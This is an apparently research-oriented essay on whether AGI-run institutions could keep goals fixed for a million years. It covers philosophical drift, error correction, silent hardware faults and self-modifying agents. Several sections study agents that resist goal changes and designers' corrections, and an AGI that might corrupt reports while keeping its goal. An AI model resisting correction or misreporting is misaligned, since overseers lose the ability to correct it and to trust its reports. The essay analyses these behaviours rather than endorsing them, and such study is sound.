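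The civilisation could try to protect itself by fixing the exact design of hedonium as its goal. Dai replied that the original design might already be bad. Another wrong argument could mislead the AIs about how to produce more of it, for instance by convincing them to engage in "acausal trade", which is bargaining with beings they can never contact, based only on reasoning about what those beings would do. The same kind of mistake could undermine a constitution if, for example, its judges accepted a brilliant but faulty proof that sampling citizens' brains measures the popular will better than an election does.

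An institution that considers 100 important new arguments a year will consider 100 million over a million years. For a 99% chance that none of them permanently misleads it, each must have no more than about a one in ten billion chance of doing so. If the institution is looking for better ways to achieve its goal, it will also pay most attention to the proposals that seem best, rather than to a random sample, and a flaw in its reasoning will make some terrible proposals seem best.

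Finnveden broadly agreed with Dai. He wrote that if a civilisation wants to keep thinking about its values, it is an open question how reliable its thinking will be. The report claims only that such a civilisation could remove the other sources of instability. The civilisation could also repeat its reasoning under many different conditions and have many people and AIs review each argument. His best guess was that a competent civilisation aiming for correct answers would probably find them, if they exist, because it is hard to stay wrong forever when many open-minded people have unlimited time to look for the mistake.

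This reply makes the requirement much easier to meet, because a mistake that somebody later discovers is not permanent. If the judges replaced elections with brain samples and found the error after 500 years, they could go back to the stored original's reading. The one-in-ten-billion figure applies only to errors that nobody ever corrects. But some errors may prevent their own correction. *Convergence and Compromise* raises the possibility of ideas that people usually adopt once they consider them, and that then make people less willing to change their minds again.

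Finnveden was also more pessimistic about people who feel strongly attached to their current views. Founders who want a fixed goal need staff who are firmly attached to the goal but open-minded about all relevant facts and arguments. Dai's example is troubling because its AIs have both traits. They never question the goal, but they lose it through a mistake about how to achieve it.

An institution could ban dangerous reasoning altogether. Dai doubted that anyone could design a filter to reliably catch every argument that exploited a flaw in their own reasoning. Finnveden answered that the institution would not need to recognise bad arguments if it were "unreasonably conservative". Most AIs would do narrow jobs, a few would work on technology, and none would do anything that looked like ethics or philosophy. He added that this seemed like a bad idea.

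Dai then questioned whether an institution could stop philosophy without stopping technology, since inventors often have to answer philosophical questions, such as how to use an invention safely. For example, engineers could develop emulation without studying philosophy, but someone would then have to decide what counts as a person to settle who could vote in the next election. An institution that wanted to avoid such questions would probably have to ban the inventions that raise them.

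Dai was also the commenter who objected that how much must be given up for lock-in matters more than whether it is feasible. He accepts that lock-in is possible if enormous sacrifices are made, so he and Finnveden hardly disagree about feasibility. An institution that stops thinking could probably avoid being argued out of its goal, but nobody knows whether one that keeps thinking could.

A solution to "metaphilosophy", the question of what makes philosophical reasoning correct, would help most. Dai hopes that people could then build AIs free of such flaws, but says he does not know how to argue that this is feasible. In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, he adds that even defending people against persuasion by AI may require solving metaphilosophy. His list of dangers there also includes concentrated power and the mistreatment of AIs, and he thinks at least one danger on the list will probably remain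 unsolved without a long pause in AI development, perhaps of several decades.

Better institutions might make up for some of what philosophers cannot settle. Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy*, an introduction to an interview with Dai, lists as an open question whether a good future requires people to agree about philosophy or institutional design is enough.

### Would every thinking institution end up in the same place?

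Even reflection that goes well could prevent founders from making an arbitrary goal last, because it might lead every institution to the same conclusions. *AGI and Lock-in* takes this possibility seriously. Institutions might converge if moral realism is correct, meaning that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them, and if reflection reliably uncovers those truths and moves institutions to act on them. They might also converge because of "evidential cooperation in large worlds", the idea that in a vast universe, your choices are evidence about what similar beings elsewhere will do, which gives you a reason to act on a compromise between your values and theirs. If either led all reflective institutions to behave alike, the paper's claim that many different goals can be stable would hold only for institutions that refused to do some kinds of philosophy.

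*Convergence and Compromise* gives reasons to doubt that reflection has such a strong effect on goals. Even if there are moral truths, most people may find them alien, and knowing them may not be enough to make anyone act on them. Suppose the constitution allows citizens to own digital minds that are built to enjoy servitude, and the AGI becomes convinced that this is wrong. Externalists think someone can believe that an act is wrong without being any less inclined to do it. If they are right, the AGI could go on enforcing the constitution, like an official who enforces a law he considers unjust. Internalists think a sincere moral belief always provides some motivation. In that case, the AGI would have some motivation to act against the constitution, and the founders would have good reason to keep it from thinking about the subject.

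If there are no independent moral truths, people would reach the same values only if they reflected in similar ways. They would need to agree on how much to trust their first intuitions, how much to value simplicity and how far to move from their present views. The essay argues that even two people who both became classical utilitarians could disagree about which experiences are best, and so about what to do with nearly all the resources they controlled. People's values seem closer than this today partly because health and wealth help with almost any goal, and partly because nobody has reflected for very long. People who start with similar values will still be close after a little reflection, but they may be far apart after much more.

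This preserves the variety of institutions' goals, but it does not keep any one institution's goals fixed. If reflection does not lead institutions toward the same goals, then nothing pulls an institution back to its original goals once they drift. The constitutional AGI's goals could end up as far from its founders' goals as from everyone else's.

The founders' best defence is to restrict the AGI to asking what the constitution requires, not whether the constitution is good. It could do this for a million years. *Convergence and Compromise* notes that politicians already use advisers in this way, choosing people who share their outlook and asking them how to put it into practice. An AGI whose only aim is to enforce a constitution may have no interest in moral truth. But this restriction is hard to maintain if the constitution contains moral words. A judge applying a ban on "cruel" punishment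 needs some view of what cruelty is, and better moral reasoning could change that view.

### What a fixed goal would cost

If an institution chose complete stagnation to avoid new dilemmas, its citizens would have to live without new medicines or any other discovery. Finnveden and colleagues think it unlikely that loyal AGIs would become unstable merely from hearing certain arguments, but if they did, the institution would also need enough surveillance to keep people from inventing or spreading those arguments.

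A body that kept its goals fixed would also keep its moral mistakes. In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill warns against locking in present values because later generations will probably understand more than we do. Stein's review, *What We Owe to the Future, William MacAskill*, describes the book's central metaphor as keeping molten glass fluid. In a later essay on path-dependence, MacAskill recalls Max Planck's suggestion that science advances as older generations die and people with better views replace them. If moral progress works the same way, designing successors to share their makers' values would end it.

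Victims have also driven a lot of moral progress by protesting, striking and persuading others. *Convergence and Compromise* observes that digital minds could lack this defence, because their makers could design them never to complain about their work, and even to enjoy it, although making them do it might still be wrong. An institution that reconsidered its rules only after complaints would never reconsider a rule that allowed such work.

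The institution might also wrong its own staff. If a thousand clerks are each reset to an earlier state every night, that is 365 billion resets in a million years. *AGI and Lock-in* warns that this might be very wrong, though it adds that very different minds may suffer from different things, so designers might be able to build AGIs that resets do not harm. But a clerk that doesn't mind being reset could still be harmed by it, just as a servant who never complains could still be mistreated. Dai notes that solving AI welfare may depend on understanding consciousness, which is notoriously difficult.

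For some constitutions, this is a problem of stability as well as ethics. The clause against depriving a person of life is an example. If the judges decided that a person is a stream of experience and that the clerks have experiences, the clause would forbid the nightly resets that help keep the constitution stable. The judges would then have to give up the resets or find a reason not to count the clerks as persons, and they would have a strong incentive to find one. An institution that had banned philosophy could not investigate whether it was doing wrong.

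### Fixing the procedure and leaving the answers open

Founders could instead build an institution that resists every kind of change except a few that it endorses, such as democratic votes or moral reflection, which *AGI and Lock-in* suggests might be good. The AGI would block a coup or a secret attempt to reprogram it, and would check its own readings for drift, but it would accept an amendment that citizens passed properly. Such an institution would need much of the same machinery as one with a rigid goal. This design would preserve the procedure for a million years, while the laws could change beyond recognition.

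MacAskill thinks we may have to lock in some institutions and ideas to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values. He calls this the "lock-in paradox" in a passage that Hanson quotes in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*. He argues that if nobody restrains competition, the ideologies that produce the greatest military power will suppress the others. He would like a "long reflection", a period safe from catastrophe, perhaps lasting many centuries, in which people work out what a good society would be before they do anything irreversible.

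Hanson replies that a central power strong enough to protect such a reflection could itself cause the lock-in MacAskill fears. He also doubts that expert deliberation has changed values much so far. Others object to who would decide. Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023) grants MacAskill's good intentions but argues that he and his movement presume to legislate for humanity without the consent of living people, let alone future ones. This is a serious objection to founding such an institution, but it does not show that the institution would fail.

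Temporary arrangements might reduce both worries. MacAskill (2025), in *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, imagines that the country leading in AI invites every other country to a constitutional convention. The delegates have a month to write a constitution for the world after AGI. If they need longer, they can adopt a temporary one for a year and then renegotiate, repeating this for as long as they need. A reader replied that a series of ever longer-lasting constitutions could also lead gradually to lock-in. Much would depend on whether the people renewing the constitution could really refuse. AGI might help, because the founders could give the AGI that enforces the constitution the goal of standing down at the end of the term unless the delegates had freely voted to renew it.

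Outsiders can also pressure a source of change that an institution's members endorse. *Convergence and Compromise* recounts how the US government put intense pressure on the Mormon Church to end polygamy, which the Church had made a defining religious practice. In 1890 the Church's president reported a divine revelation that prohibited plural marriage. Members could accept the change because it came through a channel they recognised, and most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. Where anyone can vote to amend the constitution, a faction could win more directly by designing new citizens who share its views.

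The founders would therefore need to fix some rules about who votes and how new voters come to exist, and those rules depend on what counts as a person, which copying had already made unclear. If they left this to a vote as well, they would have to decide whether the ten thousand copies could take part. The copies, if included, could settle the question in their own favour, but excluding them would leave it to people whose own votes would count for less if the copies gained the vote.

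## Whether stored goals and computations can be kept free of error

The institution has to keep an exact record of whatever the founders decide to fix, whether that is a detailed constitution or only a procedure. The stored original is a very long string of bits, and if enough of them change, a judge started from it may want something the founders never approved. Bits can change in storage, and a chip can also make a mistake while it runs the AGI. Error correction means storing or computing with planned redundancy, so that a machine can find and undo random faults. Mathematicians have proved a great deal about what error correction can do, but it is harder to establish how well real hardware fits the assumptions in their proofs.

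### Voting among copies

The simplest method is to store each bit three times and use the majority value, as the institution does with its judges' decisions. If each copy has an independent 1% chance of flipping before the next check, the majority is wrong about 0.03% of the time. With five copies the chance is about 0.001%, and each further pair of copies makes an error roughly 30 times less likely. After every vote, the machine rewrites all the copies to match the majority, so errors do not build up.

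Digital error correction works only because bits are discrete. If the signal for a 1 weakens to 0.9, the machine can round it back to 1. In an analogue device, 0.9 could be a meaningful value, and there would be no way to tell that it had once been 1. Nearly all AI today runs on discrete numbers, and *AGI and Lock-in* points out that digital computers can imitate analogue ones as precisely as needed.

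Copying every bit several times is wasteful, however. In 1948 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, proved the noisy-channel theorem, which shows how much better a code can do. A channel is anything that carries a message across space or time, including a disk that somebody writes now and reads in ten years. Its capacity is the largest share of the stored bits that can carry useful information if the reader is to recover the message reliably. When each bit flips independently with probability *p*, the capacity is

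C = 1 + *p* log₂ *p* + (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

If 1% of bits flip, the capacity is about 0.92, so founders would need only about 9% more storage than the message itself. Shannon's theorem shows that, below capacity, they can make the chance of any error as small as they like by encoding the message in long enough blocks. With simple copying, they would have to keep adding copies to reduce errors further. A good code does better because each check bit depends on many bits of the message. Any two valid blocks therefore differ in many places, and scattered flips still leave a damaged block closer to the original than to any other valid block. The theorem does not provide a way to construct such codes, but the best ones now come close to Shannon's limit.

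### Computing with unreliable parts

The institution also has to run its AGI. Each step of a computation uses the results of earlier steps, so one error can spread. If the computation were long, running it five times and voting on the final results would not help, because all five runs would have gone wrong somewhere.

John von Neumann's 1956 paper on building reliable organisms from unreliable components describes how to limit computing errors by voting at every step. Several pieces of hardware perform the same step, and the most common result becomes the input to the next. The parts that count the votes can fail too, so he duplicated them as well. If each part fails rarely enough, the share of wrong copies stays small at every stage.

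The number of copies needed grows slowly as a computation gets longer. Suppose the chance of a wrong majority at any step is about *c*^*N*, where *N* is the number of copies and *c* is less than 1. A computation with *w* steps then has an expected *w* × *c*^*N* failures. That number stays constant as *w* grows if *N* grows in proportion to the logarithm of *w*. The total work is then proportional to *w* log *w*, compared with *w* for an unprotected computation. If every extra pair of copies cuts errors by a factor of 30, a computation a million times longer needs only about eight more copies of each part.

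*AGI and Lock-in* takes this result from von Neumann and from Nicholas Pippenger's 1990 review of later work. In 1996 Daniel Spielman found a more efficient method for large parallel computations, which keeps the data in an error-correcting code while the machine works on it.

### Repair without a repairer

The part of an institution that organises all this checking could also break down. Mathematicians have studied whether a system can do without such a part, using cellular automata, which are grids of identical cells that each update based only on nearby cells. They ask whether a grid can preserve a record of whether it started as all zeros or all ones if every cell has a small chance of error at every step, forever.

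Andrei Toom showed in the 1970s that an infinite two-dimensional grid of cells can preserve stored information by correcting errors. In one of his rules, each cell takes the majority value of itself, its northern neighbour and its eastern neighbour. Suppose every cell should hold 0, but a square patch has changed to 1. The patch's north-eastern corner cell has two correct neighbours, so it switches back to 0. The cells beside it then do the same, and the patch shrinks from that corner until it is gone, however large it was. If each cell instead took the majority value of itself and all four neighbours, the square would remain, because even at a corner three of the five values would be wrong.

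A single line of cells is much harder to protect, because the states near the edge of a wrong patch don't show which side is wrong. The "positive rates conjecture" was that every noisy line eventually loses all trace of its starting state. Peter Gács completed its refutation in *Reliable Cellular Automata with Self-Organization*, using an extremely complicated design. Cells form colonies that each behave like one larger, more reliable cell, these larger cells form colonies of their own, and so on. If the chance of damage at one level is one in a thousand, it is about one in a million at the next.

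Gács had to handle damage that looks healthy, which he compares to viruses and cancer. A misplaced colony can fit its neighbours so well that the cells cannot detect which colony is wrong. Faults could also alter the program the colonies follow, so he built it into the cells' fixed rule, which faults cannot change.

These results show that noise need not eventually destroy every organised system, but they assume that faults are rare and never change the rule itself, so the proof does not cover cells that wear out permanently. Any finite grid eventually loses its stored information, although in the best known designs the time this takes grows exponentially with the grid's size. Toom's rule also makes a simple three-dimensional fault-tolerant computer possible, but every cell would give off heat while correcting errors, and in a large enough block the heat could not escape.

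### A petabyte for a billion years

A reader of *AGI and Lock-in* asked how much extra storage it would take to keep the chance of any error in a petabyte of data (a million gigabytes) below 1% over a billion years. A petabyte can hold about 500 neural networks with a trillion parameters each, at two bytes per parameter. One of the report's authors replied with a rough calculation.

The calculation starts with a failure rate of 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ flips per bit per day, taken from a post on a programmers' forum. That figure is for a computer's working memory, which is probably less stable than long-term storage. A billion years is 365 billion days, so without correction each bit would flip five or six times, and the petabyte would turn into random noise. Suppose instead that the computer keeps several copies of each bit and resets them all to the majority value once a day. If *p* is the chance that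 a copy flips in a day, the daily chance of a wrong majority is about 3*p*² with three copies and 10*p*³ with five.

| Copies of each bit | Chance of a wrong majority for one bit on one day | Expected errors in the whole petabyte over a billion years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no vote) | 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ | 4 × 10¹⁶ |
| 3 | 7 × 10⁻²² | 2 million |
| 5 | 3 × 10⁻³² | 0.0001 |
| 7 | 2 × 10⁻⁴² | 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

Five copies therefore leave about a one in ten thousand chance of any error. The daily vote matters as much as the number of copies. If the computer voted once a month, flips would have longer to accumulate, and the chance of an error would rise to about 9%.

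Voting within one building does not protect against a fire or an earthquake, so the calculation assumes five separate sites. Each is lost on 0.1% of days, or about once every three years, and the institution replaces it within a day. The chance of losing all five on the same day is 0.001 to the fifth power, or one in a million billion. Over a billion years, the probability that at least one site is always intact is 99.96%. Keeping five copies of each bit at each site takes 25 times the original storage.

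Here too, most of the protection comes from quick repair. If each replacement took a month, the institution would, on average, lose all five sites at once about 300 times in a billion years.

The reader asked whether a civilisation that devoted 96% of its storage to redundancy would fall behind its rivals. It might if it protected everything this way, but the author answered that an institution could reserve this much redundancy for a few crucial files, such as the minds of its main decision-makers, which would take little storage overall. Better error-correcting codes would reduce the storage needed further.

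### When all the copies fail together

That calculation assumes that failures are independent. Suppose instead that a common cause destroys all the sites at once, on average once in a million years. The chance of getting through a million years is then 37%, no matter how many sites there are.

A tiny amount of dependence between sites is enough to produce this. Five sites that each fail about once every three years will together fail about 1.8 million times in a million years. If, on average, one of those failures also disables the other four sites, the chance of survival falls to 37%. For a 99% chance of survival, no more than about one failure in 180 million can spread to every site.

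*AGI and Lock-in* accepts that only small hardware errors can fairly be assumed to be independent. It relies on distant copies to survive larger accidents, which it expects to be rare and usually noticeable. Leaving aside global disasters and attacks, this seems to overlook ordinary mistakes that the machines at every site would make. If all five sites run the same maintenance program, and that program mishandles a date 40,000 years from now, it could erase all five copies at once.

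Chips can also share mistakes. In 1994, users of Intel's Pentium processor found that a design error made it get certain divisions wrong. A majority vote among a thousand of those chips would not have caught the error, because they would all have given the same wrong answer.

Founders can reduce the risk of the same fault affecting several sites by using different chips and software at each site, and by updating one site long before the others. Faults still won't be fully independent, because the sites need a common format to compare their copies and a common procedure for deciding which copy is right. Founders can use error-correction theory to calculate how many copies they need for a given rate of independent faults, but the theory doesn't predict how independent the faults will be.

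### Faults in real processors

Evidence from large computer operators shows that many hardware faults are not independent. Meta's *Mitigating the effects of silent data corruption at scale* (2021) described a processor that sometimes calculated the size of a file as zero, so the software skipped the file and data went missing from a database. Engineers call it silent data corruption when a chip returns a wrong result without triggering an alarm. Meta (2025) estimated that such faults affect about one device in a thousand, whereas engineers had reduced random bit flips, such as those caused by cosmic rays, to about one per million devices.

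Training large AI models makes these faults easier to notice, because thousands of chips work on one calculation for months. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) collects figures from the companies involved. Google had such disruptions every one to two weeks while training its Gemini models, and Meta reported six in a 54-day run.

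Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, looked for silent faults in 35 million hours of work by GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing, at the Chinese company ByteDance. They found 18 incidents and 13 faulty GPUs, or roughly one incident for every 220 years of a single GPU's work. At that rate, an institution running a million such chips would have about twelve incidents a day.

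In one study of GPU faults, every fault found was a permanent defect that could recur on the same GPU. One multiplication, repeated about 920,000 times on a faulty chip, produced only three different wrong answers. So an institution that ran each step three times on one chip could get the same wrong answer more than once. If it used three different chips, the other two could easily outvote a defective one.

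The defects also develop with age, as Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *SDCs in the Wild*, a study of 23 faulty GPUs at ByteDance. Tests before deployment caught only a quarter of the faults, and 40% appeared after about a year of use. According to the manufacturer's analysis, heavy use gradually changes the electrical resistance of the circuits. Gács's proof assumes away this kind of damage, in which the part itself changes and goes on making mistakes. A durable institution must therefore keep finding and replacing worn chips, so it must also keep its chip factories running.

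Standard stress tests missed more than 60% of the faulty GPUs, because many failed only on particular data. Some gave a wrong result as rarely as once in 100 million repetitions of the task that had exposed them. After Lei and colleagues restarted one faulty GPU, it passed every test but failed again a month later.

The usual protection for computer memory would not be enough either. It typically corrects one flipped bit in a block and detects two, but it does not check calculations. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) simulated faults in a GPU's logic gates and found that most of the bit-flip errors they caused changed more than one bit. Lei and colleagues also found a single flipped bit in memory that the protection should have caught but did not.

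Silent faults are especially worrying for an AGI that keeps learning, because they could change what it learns. Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, trained models on defective machines from a real data centre. The usual measure of training error stayed about the same, but the models' weights moved away from those produced on healthy machines. Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TrainSDC*, deliberately flipped bits in small language models to find out which faults are most deceptive. Many faults caused a large disturbance that soon faded. Faults in the calculations that determine which words a model attends to caused little disturbance at first but had the largest lasting effect.

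These studies show that a hardware fault can alter a learning system while its training appears normal, but none of them tested whether a model's goals had changed.

Operators can already catch many of these faults without slowing the work much. Xia and colleagues repeat the most deceptive calculations and monitor the rest, which adds between 1.65% and 6.76% to the running time. Lei and colleagues' system slows training by only 0.86%, though later checks found one more faulty GPU, whose fault was in a part of the computation that the system did not cover. Altenbernd and colleagues found that repeating the latest training step can usually undo the damage from a harmful fault once it has been noticed.

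A dominant institution could go further and run every important computation on several different chips, comparing the outputs bit by bit. This requires healthy chips to give identical outputs from the same input, which Zheng and colleagues achieved in large training runs with no measurable loss of speed. The evidence therefore gives founders no reason to think random hardware faults are insurmountable, though it is good reason to distrust calculations like the petabyte one, which assume that faults are independent.

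### Sealed and maintained archives

Storage faults often go unnoticed too. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026) summarises two older studies. In 2007, the physics laboratory CERN wrote about 97 petabytes over six months and found 128 megabytes of permanently corrupted data, or about one byte in a billion. The other study followed 1.53 million disk drives for 41 months and recorded more than 400,000 cases in which data no longer matched its checksum, a short number computed from the data to reveal changes. About 30,000 of these were found only by scrubbing, in which a system regularly reads all its data to look for errors. Without scrubbing, they could have gone undetected until somebody needed the file.

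Founders might prefer to store the original in a durable medium. Hard disks and magnetic tapes degrade within years or decades. Microsoft's Project Silica uses a laser to write data inside glass, and a paper in *Nature* in February 2026 reported that the data could last more than 10,000 years. Microsoft's *Project Silica's advances in glass storage technology* describes a new version that uses borosilicate, the glass in ordinary kitchen cookware. According to Microsoft's *Project Silica* (2026), a plate of it holds 2 terabytes, so a petabyte would fill 500 plates. The research is complete, and the laser is the only remaining obstacle to commercial use.

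The 10,000-year estimate for the glass is an extrapolation based partly on a standard equation for how much faster materials change when they are hot. Even if it is right, 10,000 years is only 1% of a million years.

Over a million years, the main danger to a sealed archive is that the whole medium ages. If a disk loses its magnetism, every copy on it disappears, and no error-correcting code can bring back the data. Random flips are a smaller problem. At the rate in the petabyte calculation, only about 0.5% of the bits would have flipped by then, and Shannon's theorem implies that about 5% extra storage could be enough to recover everything. A sealed archive also needs somebody who can still read it and build a computer to run what it contains.

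A maintained archive avoids these problems because the institution moves the data before the medium fails. But it has to rewrite the data each time, and the copying system could go wrong. Disks that last ten years would require 100,000 rounds of copying in a million years. For a 99% chance that no round ruins every copy, the risk in each round must stay below one in 10 million. Glass plates replaced every 5,000 years would require only 200 rounds, so the risk in each could be as high as one in 20,000.

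The two kinds of archive fail in different ways, so founders should want both. The AGIs that do daily work would run from maintained copies, and the institution would regularly compare these with glass plates that no software can overwrite. A faulty update could then spoil every working copy without destroying the original. Because the plates age, the institution would replace them a few at a time and keep the old ones until it had checked the new ones on several kinds of reading device.

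### When the program runs correctly

With such precautions, an institution that stays rich and well organised could probably keep a file intact for a million years, unless something damages all the copies at once. It could also run the program in that file with very few uncorrected mistakes. But these precautions would not stop the drift caused by learning, which can occur without any hardware fault.

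Suppose the AGI engineer who designs power stations gradually comes to care more about cheap electricity than about the rights of the people whose land it uses. Five chips of different makes would produce the same result at every step of this change, so voting among them would not reveal it. The error-correcting system would then preserve the new values as reliably as it had preserved the old ones.

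## Whether an AI that rewrites itself can keep its goals

Error correction preserves a changed goal as reliably as the original, so the institution also has to stop its AGIs from changing their goals. Unlike a human official, an AGI could upgrade its own code or design the model that replaces it. Either step could change what the institution pursues, on purpose or by mistake.

### Why an agent would guard its goal

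Omohundro argued in *The basic AI drives* (2008) that almost any goal-directed system will protect its goal from modification. In a passage that Tomasik quotes, an arsonist alters an agent that loves books so that it enjoys burning them. Before the change, the agent can see that its future self would destroy the books it wants to preserve, so it has a strong reason to prevent the change. The constitutional AGI would likewise refuse an edit that made it indifferent to elections, because fewer elections would then take place.

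*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) formalizes this argument and finds that it holds only for some agents. In the paper's example, an agent plays chess through a text interface and finds a bug that lets it replace its utility function, the rule by which it scores outcomes. It could swap the rule that rewards winning for one that gives every outcome the maximum score. Whether it does so depends on how it evaluates its plans.

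| Type of agent | How it judges a plan | What it does about the bug |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | By the utility function it will have later | Uses it, because every future then gets full marks |
| Ignorant | By its present utility function, without foreseeing that the edit will change its later choices | Doesn't care either way, so it may damage itself by accident |
| Realistic | By its present utility function, taking into account how its altered self would act | Leaves it alone, because its altered self would stop trying to win |

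Everitt and his co-authors proved that if a realistic agent starts out choosing optimally, every later version of it will also choose optimally by the original standard. The agent can still rewrite itself to run faster.

The proof does not cover tampering with evidence. A realistic chess player might hack the chess program to report wins that never happened, and a constitutional AGI could keep its goal of holding free elections while corrupting reports on whether they were free. Everitt and colleagues note that a realistic agent will also resist designers who want to correct a mistaken utility function. If the agent's goal is supposed to change as it learns what people want, it will try to become an agent that no longer learns. Founders who want citizens to be able to amend the constitution must therefore make obeying proper amendments part of the AGI's goal from the start.

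Some agents have a reason to change their own goals. Suppose a blackmailer threatens an AGI that would rationally pay. The AGI might do better by giving itself an overwhelming hatred of paying and letting the blackmailer see the change. If this works, the blackmailer goes away, but the AGI keeps its new preference.

### When good judgement is slightly imperfect

No real agent always finds the best action. In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) examined agents that fall slightly short of perfect rationality in one of four ways. In three of these, the agent is slightly wrong about human values, about the world, or about how much less a later reward is worth than an earlier one. These errors don't make the agent grow worse over time, because it still does what is best according to its nearly correct knowledge and has no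 reason to change itself.

The fourth imperfection is more dangerous. An agent that sometimes picks a slightly worse action than the best one can, in the worst case, deteriorate exponentially. If its choices fall short by at most *ε*, and it values a reward one step later at *γ* times the same reward now, its loss after *t* steps can reach

*ε* / *γ*^(*t* − 1)

until it has lost everything it could have achieved.

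This is because an agent that discounts the future gives little weight to a distant disaster. With a discount of 1% per step, losing everything about 900 steps from now counts only a ten-thousandth as much as losing everything today. An agent whose choices can be wrong by that much might therefore accept an edit that ruins it 900 steps later. The table applies the formula to three agents.

| Discount per step | Largest error in a choice, as a share of all attainable value | Steps until the worst-case loss is total |
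|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 in 10,000 | About 900 |
| 1% | 1 in 10 billion | About 2,300 |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 10,000 | About 9 million |

Making the agent a million times more precise makes it last only two and a half times as long, while reducing its discount rate 10,000-fold makes it last 10,000 times as long. If each step is a year, founders who want their AGI to last a million years should worry more about how much it discounts the future than about how precise it is.

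Tětek and colleagues study the worst case because they want to know whether anyone could guarantee an agent's behaviour. They do not claim that every such agent would do as badly. They also assume that the agent can change itself in any way at any time and that nobody can correct it. The constitutional AGI would have supervisors and a stored original, so the result mainly shows why founders shouldn't rely on the AGI's own wish to keep its goal.

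### A billion changes without a failure

Eliezer Yudkowsky has long argued that an AI that repeatedly rewrites itself needs something like mathematical proof that its changes are correct. If each change has an independent chance of corrupting the goal, the risks compound as yearly hazards do. For the AI to have a 99% chance of keeping its goal through a billion changes, the risk from each can be no more than about one in a hundred billion. Tomasik quotes a passage from a 2014 paper by the AI researcher Mark Waser in which Yudkowsky says that an AI that doesn't prove its changes correct is effectively guaranteed to fail over a billion changes.

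An institution may need far fewer changes than that.

| How often the institution upgrades its AGI | Upgrades in a million years | Highest risk per upgrade for a 99% chance of no failure |
|---|---|---|
| Once a century | 10,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| Once a year | 1 million | 1 in 100 million |
| About three times a day | 1 billion | 1 in 100 billion |

Testing alone could not confirm the lowest of these risks. To be 95% confident that one change has less than a one in 100 billion chance of failing, the institution would need about 300 billion trials without a failure.

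*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) argues that if an AGI requires a proof for each change it makes to itself, the danger need not grow with each change. The paper does not promise perfect safety, because a proof is only as strong as its axioms. If the axioms are true and the proof checker works, every change with a valid proof has the property that the proof establishes. If there is a 5% chance that an axiom is false, the AGI has a 95% chance of avoiding that problem however many changes it makes, because the founders take this risk only once.

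Some failures may not be permanent, because a later version of the AGI could find and fix many of an earlier version's bugs. But if a bug affects how the AGI recognises bugs, the AGI might reject the repair. The risk of failure could also fall as the AGI improves. If the first change had a 1% chance of failing and each later change were a tenth as risky as the one before, the total risk would be only about 1.1%, even over infinitely many changes. But anyone making this argument would have to explain why the risk would keep falling so quickly.

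The first objection is stronger for an institution than for an AI working alone. Supervisors without the upgrade can still recognise a bug that the upgraded AGI cannot. The risks in the table therefore apply only to failures that get past every supervisor and then prevent anyone from restoring the earlier version.

### Why a proof system cannot vouch for itself

Suppose the constitutional AGI acts only when it can prove that an action is safe, and it wants to build a smarter successor that follows the same rule. It cannot predict everything the successor will do, because that would require being as smart as the successor. Similarly, the programmers of the chess computer Deep Blue could not have predicted all its moves without being world-class players themselves, but they knew that it was trying to win. The AGI needs a general reason to trust its successor, such as knowing that whatever the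 successor proves is true.

A theorem that the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955 is an obstacle. It applies to any formal system strong enough to do basic arithmetic. If such a system can prove "if there is a proof of this statement, then the statement is true", it can also prove the statement itself.

Suppose the AGI's system could give that assurance about every statement, including false ones such as "0 = 1". It could then prove "if there is a proof that 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", and by Löb's theorem it could also prove that 0 = 1. The system would be inconsistent, so its proofs couldn't be trusted. A consistent system can therefore give this assurance only about statements it can already prove, which doesn't help the AGI trust decisions that its successor has yet to make.

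A system can verify a weaker one, but then each successor has to rely on weaker mathematical assumptions than its predecessor. The founders could start with a system strong enough for a fixed number of handovers. An institution that upgraded once a century would need 10,000 handovers to last a million years. This seems possible in principle, but the founders would have to choose the number in advance, and the last AGI could not approve a successor.

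Yudkowsky and Herreshoff looked for agents that could approve very similar successors with the same goals, repeating the pattern like tiles on a floor. They found technical ways around the obstacle in simple settings, including partly unknown environments that involve no chance. They extended this work only crudely to agents that reason with probabilities, and left open how such agents should decide whether to change themselves.

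Fallenstein and Soares (2015) reviewed this work in *Vingean Reflection* for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which produced much of it. "Vingean" refers to the writer Vernor Vinge, who stressed how hard it is to predict a mind smarter than one's own. Fallenstein and Soares thought it unlikely that real AI would base all its behaviour on formal proofs, but considered proof the best available model of how an agent could reason about a smarter successor without predicting its every action.

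Trusting successors too readily also causes a problem, which researchers call the "procrastination paradox". Suppose the constitution requires the AGI to hold a convention at some point but sets no deadline, and a new AGI takes over every year. This year's AGI proves that its successor will act only in ways that guarantee a convention, so it leaves the job to the successor. Each successor reasons the same way, so the convention never happens, even though every AGI has what looks like a proof that it will.

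In *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) built a principle of the form "if this is provable, then it is true" into HOL4, a program for writing and checking proofs. To do so, they had to assume that a "large cardinal" exists, an infinity so large that the usual axioms of mathematics cannot prove it exists. An extension of their method needs an infinite hierarchy of these cardinals. An AGI using this method would avoid Löb's obstacle by trusting a stronger assumption that the original system could not prove.

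### Trust without certainty

Agents could also give up certainty and reason with probabilities. *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* introduced an approach by Paul Christiano in which a system assigns probabilities to statements, including statements about its own probabilities. Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, but he did not show that agents reasoning this way would keep their properties.

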